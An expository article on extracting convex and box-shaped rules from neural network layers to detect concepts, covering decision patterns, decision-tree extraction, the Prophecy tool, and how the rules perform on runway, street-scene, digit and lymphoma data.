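# Halfspaces and convex regions in neural network layers as concept detectors

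## What does it mean for a region of a layer to imply a concept?

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. Concept detectors are tests on those lists. A typical test is "if the third number is above 1 and the eighth is at most 0.5, then the animal in the photograph has stripes." The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the test then defines a region of that space. Researchers have extracted such regions, mostly halfspaces, boxes and other convex sets, from image classifiers, a collision-avoidance system for drones and language models.

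Engineers want these tests for debugging, labelling new data and monitoring a network while it runs. It is less clear what a region shows about the network, because the region may reflect how the network organises its information or only the kind of shape that the extraction method can produce. Telling these apart requires careful definitions.

### Layers, neurons and points

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. In much of this literature the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is *on* when its output is above zero and *off* when its output is zero.

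*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest papers in this line of work, includes an example network small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of two neurons each, and no biases. The neurons in the first hidden layer compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2), so the input (1, −1) produces (2, 0). The second hidden layer maps this to (1, 0), and the output layer then gives class 1 a score of 1 and class 2 a score of −1, so the network predicts class 1.

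The pair (2, 0) is the first hidden layer's *activation vector* for that input. An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer outputs for one input. The *latent space* of a layer is the space of all activation vectors it could produce. For the toy network, this space lies in a plane, but activation vectors in working networks can be much longer. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) examined a layer of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, in which each image produced a vector of 263,168 numbers.

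### Concepts as labels

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) defines a concept as anything that natural language can describe and that a person can attach to an input as a label, such as "striped", "wooden" or "rainy". These labels are usually yes/no. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, in which a concept is any distinct, reusable unit of information, even if it has no human description. A rule about a concept needs the narrower sense, a human-named property that an input has or lacks, because someone has to say which inputs have the property before anyone can score the rule.

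A yes/no label defines a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory on this definition. When every striped image is passed through the network up to some layer, the concept becomes a cloud of points in that layer's latent space. The images without stripes form a second cloud. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) starts from such a pair of positive and negative example sets. The task is then to find a region that contains the first cloud and excludes the second.

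According to *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a 2024 review, most methods represent a concept by a single neuron or by a vector that holds a weight for each neuron, and only a few use regions of latent space. But a vector gives only a direction, which, as Zhang and colleagues point out, does not determine which inputs count as instances of the concept, so a cut-off is also needed.

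### Halfspaces, boxes and convex regions

A direction and a cut-off define a *halfspace*, the set of all points a for which w·a + b > 0. Here w·a is the sum of a's coordinates, each multiplied by its own weight. The weights w set which way the flat boundary faces, and b sets its position. In a plane, the boundary is a straight line and the halfspace is everything on one side of it. Every ReLU neuron defines a halfspace, since the neuron is on exactly when its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, plus its bias, is above zero.

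The intersection of several halfspaces can be a bounded region. In a plane with coordinates a1 and a2, the condition a1 > 0 leaves the right half. Adding a2 > 0 leaves the upper right quarter. Adding a1 + a2 < 4 leaves a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* calls the intersection of finitely many halfspaces a *polyhedron*. A bounded polyhedron, such as the triangle, is usually called a *polytope*. A *box* is a polyhedron whose conditions each involve only one neuron, so it sets a lower bound, an upper bound or both on each neuron involved. The triangle is not a box, because its slanted side depends on both coordinates.

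All these shapes are *convex*, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in the region stays in the region. A crescent is not convex. Joining convex conditions with AND preserves convexity, because if two points lie in both regions, so does the segment between them. Joining conditions with OR can destroy it. For example, "a1 < 1 or a1 > 3" holds at 0 and at 4 but not at 2, halfway between. NOT doesn't always preserve convexity either. The outside of a halfspace is another halfspace (with its boundary), but the outside of a bounded box is not convex because it has a hole in it.

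Most published rules are lists of conditions on single neurons joined by AND, so their regions are convex regardless of the network. Gopinath and colleagues chose on/off conditions in 2019 partly because they are easy to compute and have simple mathematical descriptions. Since the form of such a rule makes its region convex, the convexity is not evidence that the concept itself occupies a convex region.

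A region that is convex in one layer also need not be convex in input space. Suppose a network has a single input x, and its first layer computes a1 = ReLU(x − 1) and a2 = ReLU(−x − 1). The halfspace a1 + a2 > 0 in that layer is convex, but it corresponds to two separate intervals of the input, x > 1 and x < −1. The 2019 paper proves that, for ReLU networks in general, a region defined by on/off conditions at one inner layer corresponds to a union of convex regions of input space. A convex region of a layer can also contain many activation vectors that no input produces. In the same network, the inputs 3 and −3 give the activation vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), but no input gives their midpoint, (1, 1). Zhang and colleagues note that the part of a convex region that real data occupy need not be convex.

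### Rules and their direction

A *rule* has the form "precondition implies postcondition". The precondition is a region of latent space, and the postcondition is a concept, such as "striped". A true rule gives a *sufficient* condition: whenever the activation vector lies in the region, the concept is present. It does not give a *necessary* condition, one that every instance of the concept must meet, so a true rule can still miss most instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life, which illustrate the reverse case because they are not sufficient.

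The toy network from 2019 has such a rule. It predicts class 1 whenever the first neuron of the first hidden layer is on and the second is off. With the second neuron at zero, one neuron in the next layer receives 0.5 times a positive number and stays on, while the other receives −0.5 times the same number and goes off, so class 1 gets the higher score. The network can also predict class 1 when the precondition fails, as it does for the input (1, 0), where both neurons of the first hidden layer are on.

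Three numbers describe a rule's performance on a dataset. *Support* is the number of inputs that satisfy the precondition, meaning they fall in the region. *Precision* is the share of those inputs that also satisfy the postcondition, meaning they have the concept. *Recall* is the share of inputs satisfying the postcondition that also satisfy the precondition. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) defines precision as TP/(TP + FP) and recall as TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of inputs that satisfy both conditions, FP is the number that satisfy only the precondition, and FN is the number that satisfy only the postcondition.

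Suppose the rule is "a1 > 1 and a2 ≤ 0.5 implies striped", and the dataset has ten images, five of them striped.

| Image | a1 | a2 | Rule fires | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.0 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.3 | yes | no |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | no | no |
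| 9 | 2.6 | 0.9 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.1 | no | no |

The rule fires on four images, so its support is 4. Three of the four are striped, which makes the precision 75%. The rule fires on three of the five striped images, so its recall is 60%. Whether 75% is good precision depends on how common stripes are. Half of the images here are striped, so a rule that fired on every image would have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

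Tightening the second condition to a2 ≤ 0.2 removes images 2 and 4. Recall falls to 40%, and precision rises to 100% but is now computed from only two images. Another option is to keep the original rule and add a second, "a1 between 2 and 2.4 and a2 > 1.5", which captures image 5. Joining the two rules with OR gives 80% precision and 80% recall, but the combined region is no longer convex, because the point (2.2, 1.0) lies between the two boxes and belongs to neither.

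Real rules can have a much larger gap between precision and recall than this. In the Prophecy paper, Gopinath and colleagues report a rule for the handwritten digit 2 with a precision of about 95% and a recall of about 18% on held-out images. When the rule fires, the image is very probably a 2 that the network has recognised, but its failure to fire is only weak evidence against this because the rule misses most such images.

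### Every input, or the inputs in a sample

The tightened rule above and the rule for the toy network are both "100% precise", but the toy network's rule is much stronger because it has no exceptions at all, while the tightened rule has none among ten images.

In their 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues state the strong version as a claim that for every input X that satisfies the precondition, the network's output on X has the property P. Establishing this takes a proof. A proof may be infeasible for large networks, and they allow a weaker claim, that P holds with at least some chosen probability given the precondition, under some distribution of inputs. A count on held-out data is weaker still, because it only estimates that probability for inputs like the ones in the sample. Most rules in the literature begin as candidates from a decision tree, which splits data by one threshold at a time,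 and researchers usually keep only the candidates with no exceptions in the training data. A training precision of 100% is then a result of the selection and is little evidence of how the rule will perform on new inputs.

Authors use the word "sufficient" for different claims. In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) search the language model Gemma-2-2B for small sets of neuron values that keep the model's next word fixed when they edit the prompt. They call a set sufficient if the next word stays the same in at least 90% of the edited prompts, which is a statistical standard that allows exceptions. Their "precision" also differs from the one above, because they force the neurons to the chosen values instead of using inputs that produce those values naturally.

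### Three kinds of postcondition

The right side of the arrow also varies. In some papers it is the *predicted class*, such as the network outputting "zebra". In others it is a *correct prediction*, meaning that the network's output matches the true label, whatever that label is. The third option is a *human concept*, such as "striped", or "shadow present" in a photograph of an airport runway. Prophecy, a tool for extracting rules, has separate settings for the first two and for their combination, and it accepts labels from the user for everything else.

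The postconditions "predicts zebra", "correct" and "striped" can differ when a network makes mistakes. If it classifies a horse as a zebra, "predicts zebra" is true, but "correct" and "striped" are false. If it classifies a zebra as a horse, only "striped" is true. A rule can therefore work well for one postcondition and poorly for another on the same images.

They also differ in how they can be checked. The network computes the predicted class, so a solver can in principle search all inputs for an exception. Nothing in the network defines an image's true label or whether it contains stripes. Proving a rule about stripes for every possible image would require a formula for which images are striped. Researchers lack one, so they rely on labelled samples. For example, Prophecy used true labels to extract a rule for images that the network correctly classifies as 5, but the solver proved, in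 15 seconds, only that the network outputs 5 throughout a bounded region around the supporting examples.

Finding a region that matches a concept also means different things for output classes and for other concepts. In a standard classifier, the class scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's outputs. The condition "class c scores higher than every other class" is therefore a list of halfspaces joined by AND, which gives each predicted class an exact convex region in that layer. The arithmetic guarantees no such region for a concept like stripes, which is not an output class. Schwalbe is accordingly interested mainly in concepts that the network does not output, like body parts in a pedestrian detector. A good rule for one of these is a finding about what information the layer carries, though Barez and colleagues caution that this type of evidence is usually correlational and does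 not show that the network uses the information.

Some studies fall between the categories. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Formica and colleagues use the ten digits and a few groups of them, such as "circle" for 0, 6, 8 and 9, as "features". Before building their decision trees, they discarded every training image that the network had misclassified. In the remaining data, an image is a 7 exactly when the network classifies it as a 7, so a rule for one is also a rule for the other.

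## How are such rules extracted from a trained network?

Most of the rules described so far come from one line of research, which began in 2019. The first rules used on/off conditions on ReLU neurons as preconditions and the network's own predictions as postconditions. Later papers replaced the on/off conditions with numerical thresholds and the predictions with human concepts, and the Prophecy tool now offers all of these options. The learning algorithm, a decision tree, has hardly changed, and it determines much of the regions' shape.

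### Decision patterns

Gopinath, Taly and colleagues (2019) built their rules from *decision patterns* in *Finding Invariants in Deep Neural Networks*, an early version of *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. A decision pattern marks some neurons as on or off and leaves the rest free. An input satisfies the pattern if every marked neuron has the marked status. The idea comes from program analysis, where different paths through a program's branches correspond to different behaviour. They hypothesised that different on/off patterns in a network likewise correspond to different behaviour.

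Their main theorem states that the inputs satisfying a *closed* pattern form a convex region of input space. A pattern is closed if, for every neuron it marks as on or off, it also marks all the earlier neurons that feed into that neuron, directly or through other layers. The convex region consists of the inputs X that satisfy a linear inequality for every marked neuron, W·X + b > 0 if the neuron is on and W·X + b ≤ 0 if it is off. W and b differ from neuron to neuron and follow from the network's weights and biases.

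The proof proceeds layer by layer. A neuron in the first hidden layer applies ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs, so whether it is on or off depends on one linear inequality in the input. Once the pattern fixes that status, the neuron outputs either the weighted sum (if on) or zero (if off), and both are linear in the input. A neuron in the next layer therefore adds up linear expressions, so its status also depends on a linear inequality in the input, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Each inequality defines a halfspace, so the inputs that satisfy all of them form an intersection of halfspaces, which is convex.

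The toy network from the previous section shows this in numbers. Call its first-layer neurons N11 and N12 and its second-layer neurons N21 and N22, and let y1 and y2 be the scores of the two classes. The full set of weights is:

- N11 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- N12 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12)
- N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11 + 0.1·N12)
- y1 = N21 − N22
- y2 = −N21 + N22

The pattern {N11 on, N12 off} is closed because only the inputs feed these two neurons. Its region is x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which is a quarter of the plane.

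### Patterns on a single layer

The pattern {N21 on, N22 off} also implies class 1, since y1 is then positive and y2 negative. Its region is convex in the second layer's latent space, because it consists of the points where one coordinate is above zero and the other equals zero. But the pattern isn't closed, because it doesn't specify whether N11 and N12 are on or off. Finding the matching inputs requires going through every combination of statuses for those two neurons. With k neurons feeding a pattern there are 2^k combinations, so here there are four.

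| N11 | N12 | Weighted sum entering N21 | Inputs that satisfy the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0.5·(x1 − x2) | x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0 |
| on | on | 0.3·x1 − 0.7·x2 | x1 + x2 > 0 and 3·x1 > 7·x2 |
| off | on | −0.2·(x1 + x2) | none |
| off | off | 0 | none |

Filling in N11 and N12 makes the pattern closed, so by the theorem each row gives a convex piece or nothing. The original pattern corresponds to the union of these pieces. The condition on N22 excludes nothing, because the sum entering N22 is below zero whenever N21 is on.

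Here the two pieces happen to form a single convex wedge, x1 > x2 and 3·x1 > 7·x2, but a rule's input region is not always convex. The pattern {N21 off} is an equally good rule, since it implies that class 1 does not score higher than class 2, and its input region is everything outside the wedge. This region is not convex, because it contains the inputs (4, 2) and (−2, −2) but not their midpoint (1, 0), which turns N21 on.

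Closed patterns tend to cover very few inputs, which gave Gopinath and colleagues a practical reason to give up convexity in input space. They tested a small handwritten-digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons each. Half of the 22 closed patterns they list covered fewer than 20 of the 60,000 training images, and two covered only one image each. Each of the six patterns they list that constrain only one layer covered more than 3,000. Sample images from the closed patterns' regions looked alike, while those from the single-layer patterns' regions showed the same digit written in different ways.

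The choice of layer matters because a pattern close to the output may only restate the prediction. In the toy network, "N21 on" is equivalent to "class 1 wins", so as a rule for class 1 it has perfect precision and recall but doesn't explain how the network reaches that prediction.

### Growing a region from one input

The 2019 paper has two extraction methods. One starts from a single input and uses a solver, a program that either proves that a pattern implies the postcondition or looks for an input that breaks the implication. The method first records the status of every neuron for that input, which gives a closed pattern covering the whole network. It then greedily drops conditions as long as the solver can still prove the implication.

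For the input (1, −1), the starting pattern is {N11 on, N12 off, N21 on, N22 off}. The method first drops conditions one layer at a time, beginning with the last layer. The pattern still implies class 1 without the second-layer conditions. Dropping the first-layer conditions too leaves no conditions, and the implication fails, so the first layer is the critical one. The method then restores that layer's conditions and tries to drop them one at a time. "N11 on" is not enough alone, because (4, 3) satisfies it but is assigned to class 2. "N12 off" is not enough either, because (−2, −2) satisfies it but turns every neuron off, so the classes tie at zero. The method therefore keeps both conditions, and the result is {N11 on, N12 off}.

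The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer. That is about 20 for the digit classifier, whereas trying every subset of its 100 neurons would take around 2^100. Because the method does not try every subset, the rule it finds is only *minimal*, meaning that none of its conditions can be removed. Another starting input may lead to a larger region. Every rule is closed, and therefore convex in input space, and comes with a proof. But it covers only inputs that the network processes in the same way as one example, and each solver call can require a lot of computation.

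### Learning regions from data

The other method became the standard one. It works on a single layer and uses a dataset instead of repeated solver calls:

1. Run the network on every input in the dataset and record which neurons in the chosen layer are on.
2. Label each record according to whether the postcondition holds for that input.
3. Grow a *decision tree* on the records. Each node of the tree tests one neuron and sends the "on" records down one branch and the "off" records down the other.
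4. Keep the *pure leaves*, the end points of the tree where all records have the same label, and discard the mixed ones.
5. Read the path from the root of the tree to each pure leaf as a rule. The tests along the path, joined by AND, are the precondition, and the leaf's label is the postcondition.
6. Rank the rules by support, then check the best ones with a solver or on held-out data.

If the postcondition is a predicted class, the labels in step 2 can be the classes themselves, so one tree produces rules for every class.

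The paper illustrates the method with five inputs to the toy network:

| Input | N11 | N12 | Class 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

Gopinath and colleagues draw a decision tree that first tests whether neuron N11 is on. If N11 is off, the leaf is pure and class 1 does not win. If N11 is on, the tree tests N12. The branch with N12 off is pure and contains two inputs. Class 1 wins for both, which gives the rule "N11 on and N12 off implies class 1". The branch with both neurons on contains (1, 0) and (4, 3), which have different labels, so the method discards it.

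The data give no reason to prefer this particular tree. *Decision Trees*, part of the guide to scikit-learn, the library that Prophecy uses, describes a greedy procedure that chooses the split at each node that leaves the labels least mixed. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, which for yes/no labels is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes". It is zero for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. The procedure averages the impurity of the two branches, weighted by the number of records in each. For the five inputs, this average is 0.30 when splitting on N11 and 0.27 when splitting on N12, so the procedure would test N12 first. The branch with N12 off is pure, so it ends there and gives the rule "N12 off implies class 1".

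That rule is false because it fails at (−2, −2), which isn't among the five inputs. It has 100% precision on those five, exactly like the paper's rule, so the sample alone can't distinguish the two. When the solver finds such a counterexample, the 2019 paper's method finds every neuron in the layer that has the same status for all the supporting inputs and adds those statuses to the rule as conditions. Here N11 is on for both supporting inputs, and adding that condition recovers the true rule.

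*Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) also grows a tree on the on/off states of each layer, but for a different purpose. It sets no limit on the tree's depth and measures how accurately the whole tree classifies inputs, whereas Gopinath and colleagues need only some of the leaves to be good.

### From on/off to thresholds, from classes to concepts

An on/off tree cannot separate (1, 0) from (4, 3), because both neurons are on for both inputs. But N12's value is 1 for the first input and 7 for the second, so a test such as "N12 ≤ 4" separates them. Later versions of the method allow such tests, with any threshold on any neuron in the layer. A path can test the same neuron more than once. For example, "N12 > 0.5" followed by "N12 ≤ 4" confines N12 to an interval. Together, the tests along a path describe a box. On/off conditions are the special case where every threshold is zero.

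Thresholds also make purity much easier to reach. Two inputs with different activation vectors differ in at least one neuron, so some threshold separates them. A tree that is free to keep splitting can therefore sort any training set into pure leaves, even one with randomly assigned labels. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that every leaf was pure in its experiments. When rules use thresholds, then, the existence of pure boxes is not evidence about the concept. The evidence has to come from how many inputs a box covers and how well it performs on new ones. scikit-learn's guide warns that a tree with few samples in a space of many dimensions is very likely to overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of the training data.

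The other change was to the labels the tree learns from, which a person can supply instead of the network. In *feature-guided analysis*, a 2023 version of the method, step 2 gives each activation vector a label such as "shadow present" or "shadow absent" in place of a predicted class. The later steps stay the same. According to a replication study by Formica and colleagues, the original experiments used 450 images of airport runways labelled for 12 features and 4,000 street images labelled for 8. The selected rules averaged 3.5 conditions for the runway network (three for "shadow present") and about 18 for the street scenes.

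Because the original code was not public, the replication team rebuilt the method by adapting Prophecy. Their version grows a separate tree for each concept, so an image of the digit 1 can count as both "1" and "line", a label they gave to 1, 4 and 7. The purity requirement is so strict that the method discards a leaf in their example tree where 66 of the 69 images have the feature.

From each tree, they then kept only the pure leaf with the most images. To raise recall, the ensembles paper joins several boxes from the same tree with OR. The user can take a fixed number of the rules with the highest recall, keep adding rules until the recall on the training data passes a chosen level, or take every rule with above-average recall. Since each input ends up in exactly one leaf, the boxes never overlap and their recalls simply add up. The paper's example has two rules:

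- N31 ≤ 4.32 and N45 ≤ 1.94, with a recall of 72.5%
- N31 > 4.32 and N39 ≤ 3.29, with a recall of 27.5%

N31, N39 and N45 are neurons in the same layer. The two rules together cover every instance, but their combined region, like the pair of boxes for stripes, is not convex.

### The Prophecy tool

In the 2019 prototype, users had to edit the code to change the type of rule and had to call the solver themselves. Prophecy turns the procedure into three commands. *Analyze* collects the activation vectors, labels them, grows the tree, extracts the pure leaves and tests the rules on held-out data. *Prove* passes the rule with the highest support to a solver. *Monitor* checks new inputs against rules for correct and incorrect predictions while the network is in use. It counts the matching rules of each kind across several layers and outputs the label with more matches, "correct" or "incorrect",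 or "uncertain" if there is a tie.

Prophecy stores each rule as a list of neurons, a list of conditions on them (the "signature") and the support. The user chooses the layer, usually a fully connected one near the output, and whether to use on/off conditions or thresholds. Users can also supply their own labels, so the tool works for networks that aren't classifiers. For example, Gopinath and colleagues used it on a network that predicts the noise level of an aircraft wing section. They counted a prediction as correct if its error was below the network's average error of 0.192, and extracted rules for correct and incorrect predictions.

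If the user supplies the activation vectors, Prophecy doesn't have to run the network. It was applied to CLIP this way, using vectors recorded for 497 images of cars and trucks, 97 of which CLIP had misclassified. Prophecy extracted rules from these vectors in 81 seconds, and the rule for correct classification had six conditions. CLIP's activation vectors are so long that the tree had more than 500 neurons to choose from for every image, which is the situation that scikit-learn's guide warns about.

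### The shape that the tree imposes

The exact region for class 1 is known in both layers of the toy network, so it can be compared with what a tree can return. Class 1 wins exactly when the second-layer neuron N21 is on, and a tree on that layer can find this single condition. In the first layer, the same class occupies the halfspace 0.5·N11 − 0.2·N12 > 0, or 5·N11 > 2·N12. Its boundary is slanted, so no box is equal to it. A tree on the first layer could at best return boxes inside the halfspace, such as "N11 > 1 and N12 ≤ 2.5". That box misses the input (3, 1), for which N11 is 2 and N12 is 4, although class 1 wins there. More boxes could fill in more of the halfspace in steps along the slanted boundary, but no finite number would fill it completely. Someone who saw only the boxes might wrongly think that class 1 is box-shaped in the first layer.

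The same thing happens in working networks. The Prophecy paper gives an example rule for the digit 5, taken from a layer with ten neurons, one for each digit's score. As with any predicted class, the exact region is where the score for 5 is higher than every other score. Each comparison involves two neurons, so all the boundaries are slanted. The tree returned a box in which the score for 5 is above 2,202.6 and each other score is below its own fixed limit. The box covers about 81% of the training images that the network correctly classifies as 5, whereas the exact condition would cover all of them. The box also includes points outside the exact region. The limit for 9 is 2,664, so the box contains points where 9 scores 2,600 and 5 scores only 2,300, though perhaps no image produces such scores.

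The replication study also has rules that use boxes to approximate regions known to have a different shape. For six of the ten digits, the best rule came from the layer of final scores, and each of these six rules starts by requiring a high score for its digit.

The restriction comes from testing one neuron at a time. *Oblique* decision trees test a weighted sum of several variables at each node, so one test could represent 5·N11 > 2·N12. *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* explains that ordinary trees divide a space into boxes parallel to its axes, while oblique trees divide it into general polyhedra. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) reports that axis-parallel trees extracted from neural networks can produce an intractably large number of rules, because the networks' decision boundaries are usually not parallel to the axes. Oblique rules are harder to read, since each condition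 may involve every neuron in the layer.

Oblique trees would remove the alignment with the neurons, but each leaf would still be convex because it would be an intersection of halfspaces. If the concept occupied a crescent, the tree would divide it into convex pieces, and the piece with the highest support would make an acceptable rule.

Whether a concept's region in the latent space is an axis-aligned box depends on how it lies relative to the neuron axes, but whether it is convex does not. Suppose we rotate the axes of the first layer's plane until one is perpendicular to the line 5·N11 = 2·N12. Class 1 then becomes a single threshold on that axis, which a tree would find immediately. The box "N11 > 1 and N12 ≤ 2.5" is tilted relative to the new axes, so it is no longer a box in those coordinates. Both regions are still convex, because rotation maps straight segments to straight segments.

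The neurons are not arbitrary axes, because ReLU acts on each one separately. A concept could line up with a few of them, as class 1 does with N21, and a short rule with high recall on new data hints at such alignment. A stronger test would be to rotate the activation vectors at random, grow the tree again and compare the two trees. If the rotated tree needed many more conditions to do as well, the neurons' own axes would matter to the concept. If it did as well with a similar number, the box's position would be due to the tree learner.

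## How well do the rules hold on new data?

Every pure leaf has 100% precision on the images used to build the tree, so its rule can only be judged on new images. Even on new images, precision is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the concept's *base rate*, the share of all test images that have the concept.

### Runways and street scenes

The first tests of rules for human concepts date from 2023 and cover two networks. TaxiNet, a Boeing network, takes an image of a runway and outputs two numbers: how far the plane's nose is from the centre line, and the angle between the plane's heading and the line. The researchers labelled 450 images by hand, extracted rules from half of them and tested the rules on the other half. They looked for rules in the three layers just before the output, which have 100, 50 and 10 neurons. In their replication study, Formica and colleagues list the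 results for the best rule for each concept:

| Concept | Conditions | Recall, extraction half | Precision, test half | Recall, test half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line: present | 4 | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Centre line: absent | 2 | 40% | 100% | 12% |
| Shadow: present | 3 | 86% | 100% | 69% |
| Shadow: absent | 3 | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Skid marks: dark | 2 | 53% | 94% | 44% |
| Skid marks: light | 4 | 98% | 93% | 95% |
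| Skid marks: none | 2 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Position: left | 3 | 91% | 100% | 75% |
| Position: right | 3 | 90% | 92% | 95% |
| Position: on the line | 6 | 45% | 14% | 46% |
| Heading: away | 3 | 65% | 62% | 91% |
| Heading: towards | 7 | 83% | 74% | 17% |

The rules average 77% precision and 62% recall. The twelve concepts belong to five groups, and the base rates within a group add up to at most 100%, so the average base rate is at most 42%. The rules are therefore more precise, on average, than random guessing, whose expected precision equals the base rate.

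Some rules did far worse than the average. The rule for "no skid marks" did not find a single correct image in the test half, which Formica and colleagues attribute to its being based on only five training images. The rule for "on the line" was wrong about six times out of seven. The rule for "heading towards" covered 83% of its concept in one half of the data and 17% in the other, which suggests that it mostly described the particular images it came from. All of these rules had 100% precision on the extraction half, so an engineer could not have predicted these failures from that figure.

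Some of the good scores also partly reflect how common the concept is in the test images. The two centre-line rows are consistent with a test half of 200 images that show the line and 25 that don't. If those counts are right, the rule for "present" fired on all 200 images with the line and on 15 of the 25 without it. Its precision is 93%, but a rule that fired on every image would get 89%. The rule for "absent" found three of the 25 images without the line.

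The rule for "shadow present" is much more impressive. It caught 69% of the shadows in the test half with no false alarms, even though TaxiNet doesn't output anything about shadows. The rules for heading, which the network does estimate, did worse. I wouldn't read much into the ranking with so few images, but the shadow rule is a fairly good sign that a layer can represent a concept outside the network's task.

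The other network, YOLOv4-Tiny, finds objects in street scenes. The team trained it on nuImages, a public collection of 93,000 city driving images annotated with details such as whether a vehicle is parked. They extracted rules from a layer with 798,720 neurons, using 2,000 images, and tested the rules on another 2,000. The rules had 10 to 29 conditions each and averaged 74% precision and 32% recall.

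The eight YOLOv4-Tiny concepts form four pairs, such as "pedestrian present" and "pedestrian absent". If every image counts as one or the other, the average base rate is exactly 50%, and the rules' average precision is about 24 points higher. But on average, rules that looked perfect during extraction were wrong on one in four of the new images they flagged, and they missed two thirds of the images they should have flagged. The best rule, for "vehicle present", reached 91% precision and 59% recall, possibly in part because vehicles are common in street scenes. The other seven had precision between 69% and 77%.

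### What the TaxiNet rules revealed about errors

The TaxiNet team also used the rules to study the network's errors. Domain experts had specified that the network's outputs should be within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the true values. The team labelled all 2,000 test images with the centre-line rules, and labelled more images with the rules for shadows and skid marks. They then compared the network's errors on images with and without each concept.

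TaxiNet did badly on images with shadows or dark skid marks, and a large share of those predictions fell outside the specification. It also had trouble when there was no centre line, which is unsurprising because a network that tracks a line must then guess from other clues. The findings on shadows and skid marks are more useful because an engineer can collect more such images and retrain the network. The centre-line rules could also filter out unsuitable images while the plane is moving.

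The comparison needs labels for shadows and skid marks. Labelling the 2,000 images by hand would have worked just as well, but using the rules saved labour and added some noise to the labels. The rule for "centre line present" fired on 1,822 of the 2,000 images and the rule for "absent" on 79. If 7% of the "present" labels were wrong, as in the test half, about 130 images without a line were labelled "present", more than the 79 correctly labelled "absent". The researchers checked only some of the labels by eye.

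Labelling the 450 images by hand revealed that they all showed cloudy days with good visibility, and that there were no objects on any runway apart from runway lights. The test half came from the same collection, so the precision and recall figures measure how well the rules work on new images taken under those conditions, not at night or in rain.

### Digits and lymphoma

Boeing's images are proprietary and the original team did not share its retrained YOLOv4-Tiny, so Formica and colleagues applied their rebuilt version of the method to two other networks. One classifies the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The other classifies tissue images into three types of lymphoma: chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL), follicular lymphoma (FL) and mantle cell lymphoma (MCL).

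| Network | Concepts | Conditions per rule | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 12 | 3.5 | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| YOLOv4-Tiny | 8 | 18.1 | 47% | 74% | 32% |
| MNIST digits | 14 | 23.4 | 59% | 99.6% | 60% |
| Lymphoma | 6 | 14.0 | 48% | 99.4% | 46% |

(All figures are averages over the concepts.)

The new rules were almost never wrong, and their recall barely changed between training and test images, whereas recall dropped by 13 and 15 points in the two older case studies. Base rates can't explain the high precision, because each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST and even the broadest digit concept covers only four of the ten digits. Formica and colleagues conclude that their results confirm that the method is mature.

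I think this conclusion is too generous, because the concepts were much easier. Each one is either a class that the network outputs or a combination of such classes. The fourteen digit concepts are the ten digits and four unions of digits: "2 and 7", "9 and 6", "line" (1, 4 and 7) and "circle" (0, 6, 8 and 9). The lymphoma concepts are the three types and the three pairs of types, and a pair such as "CLL or FL" means the same as "not MCL".

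Many of the digit rules are also based almost directly on the network's answer. Formica and colleagues extracted rules at three points: (1) the first dense layer before ReLU, (2) the same layer after ReLU, and (3) the last dense layer before the step that turns scores into probabilities. According to the ensembles paper of 2026, the two dense layers have 128 and 10 neurons, so point 3 consists of the ten class scores. The published rules fit this numbering, since those at point 1 use neuron numbers as high as 118, and the conditions shown for point 3 use none above 9. At least eight of the fourteen rules come from point 3: the six single-digit rules mentioned above, "9 and 6", and "line". Rules based on the class scores should not often be wrong, because the network itself misclassifies at most 4% of the images.

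The lymphoma data have a different problem. Formica and colleagues cut the original 374 labelled images into 514,624 small, overlapping patches. Nobody had labelled the patches, and some may show no sign of lymphoma. The researchers kept only the 442,398 that an existing lymphoma network classified with a score above 95%, which removed the 14% that scored lowest. That network came from the same earlier work as the networks they studied, and they used its classifications to count the patches of each type. A rule that does well on the remaining patches has matched the confident predictions of a lymphoma classifier, which is much easier than recognising the disease in an arbitrary piece of tissue.

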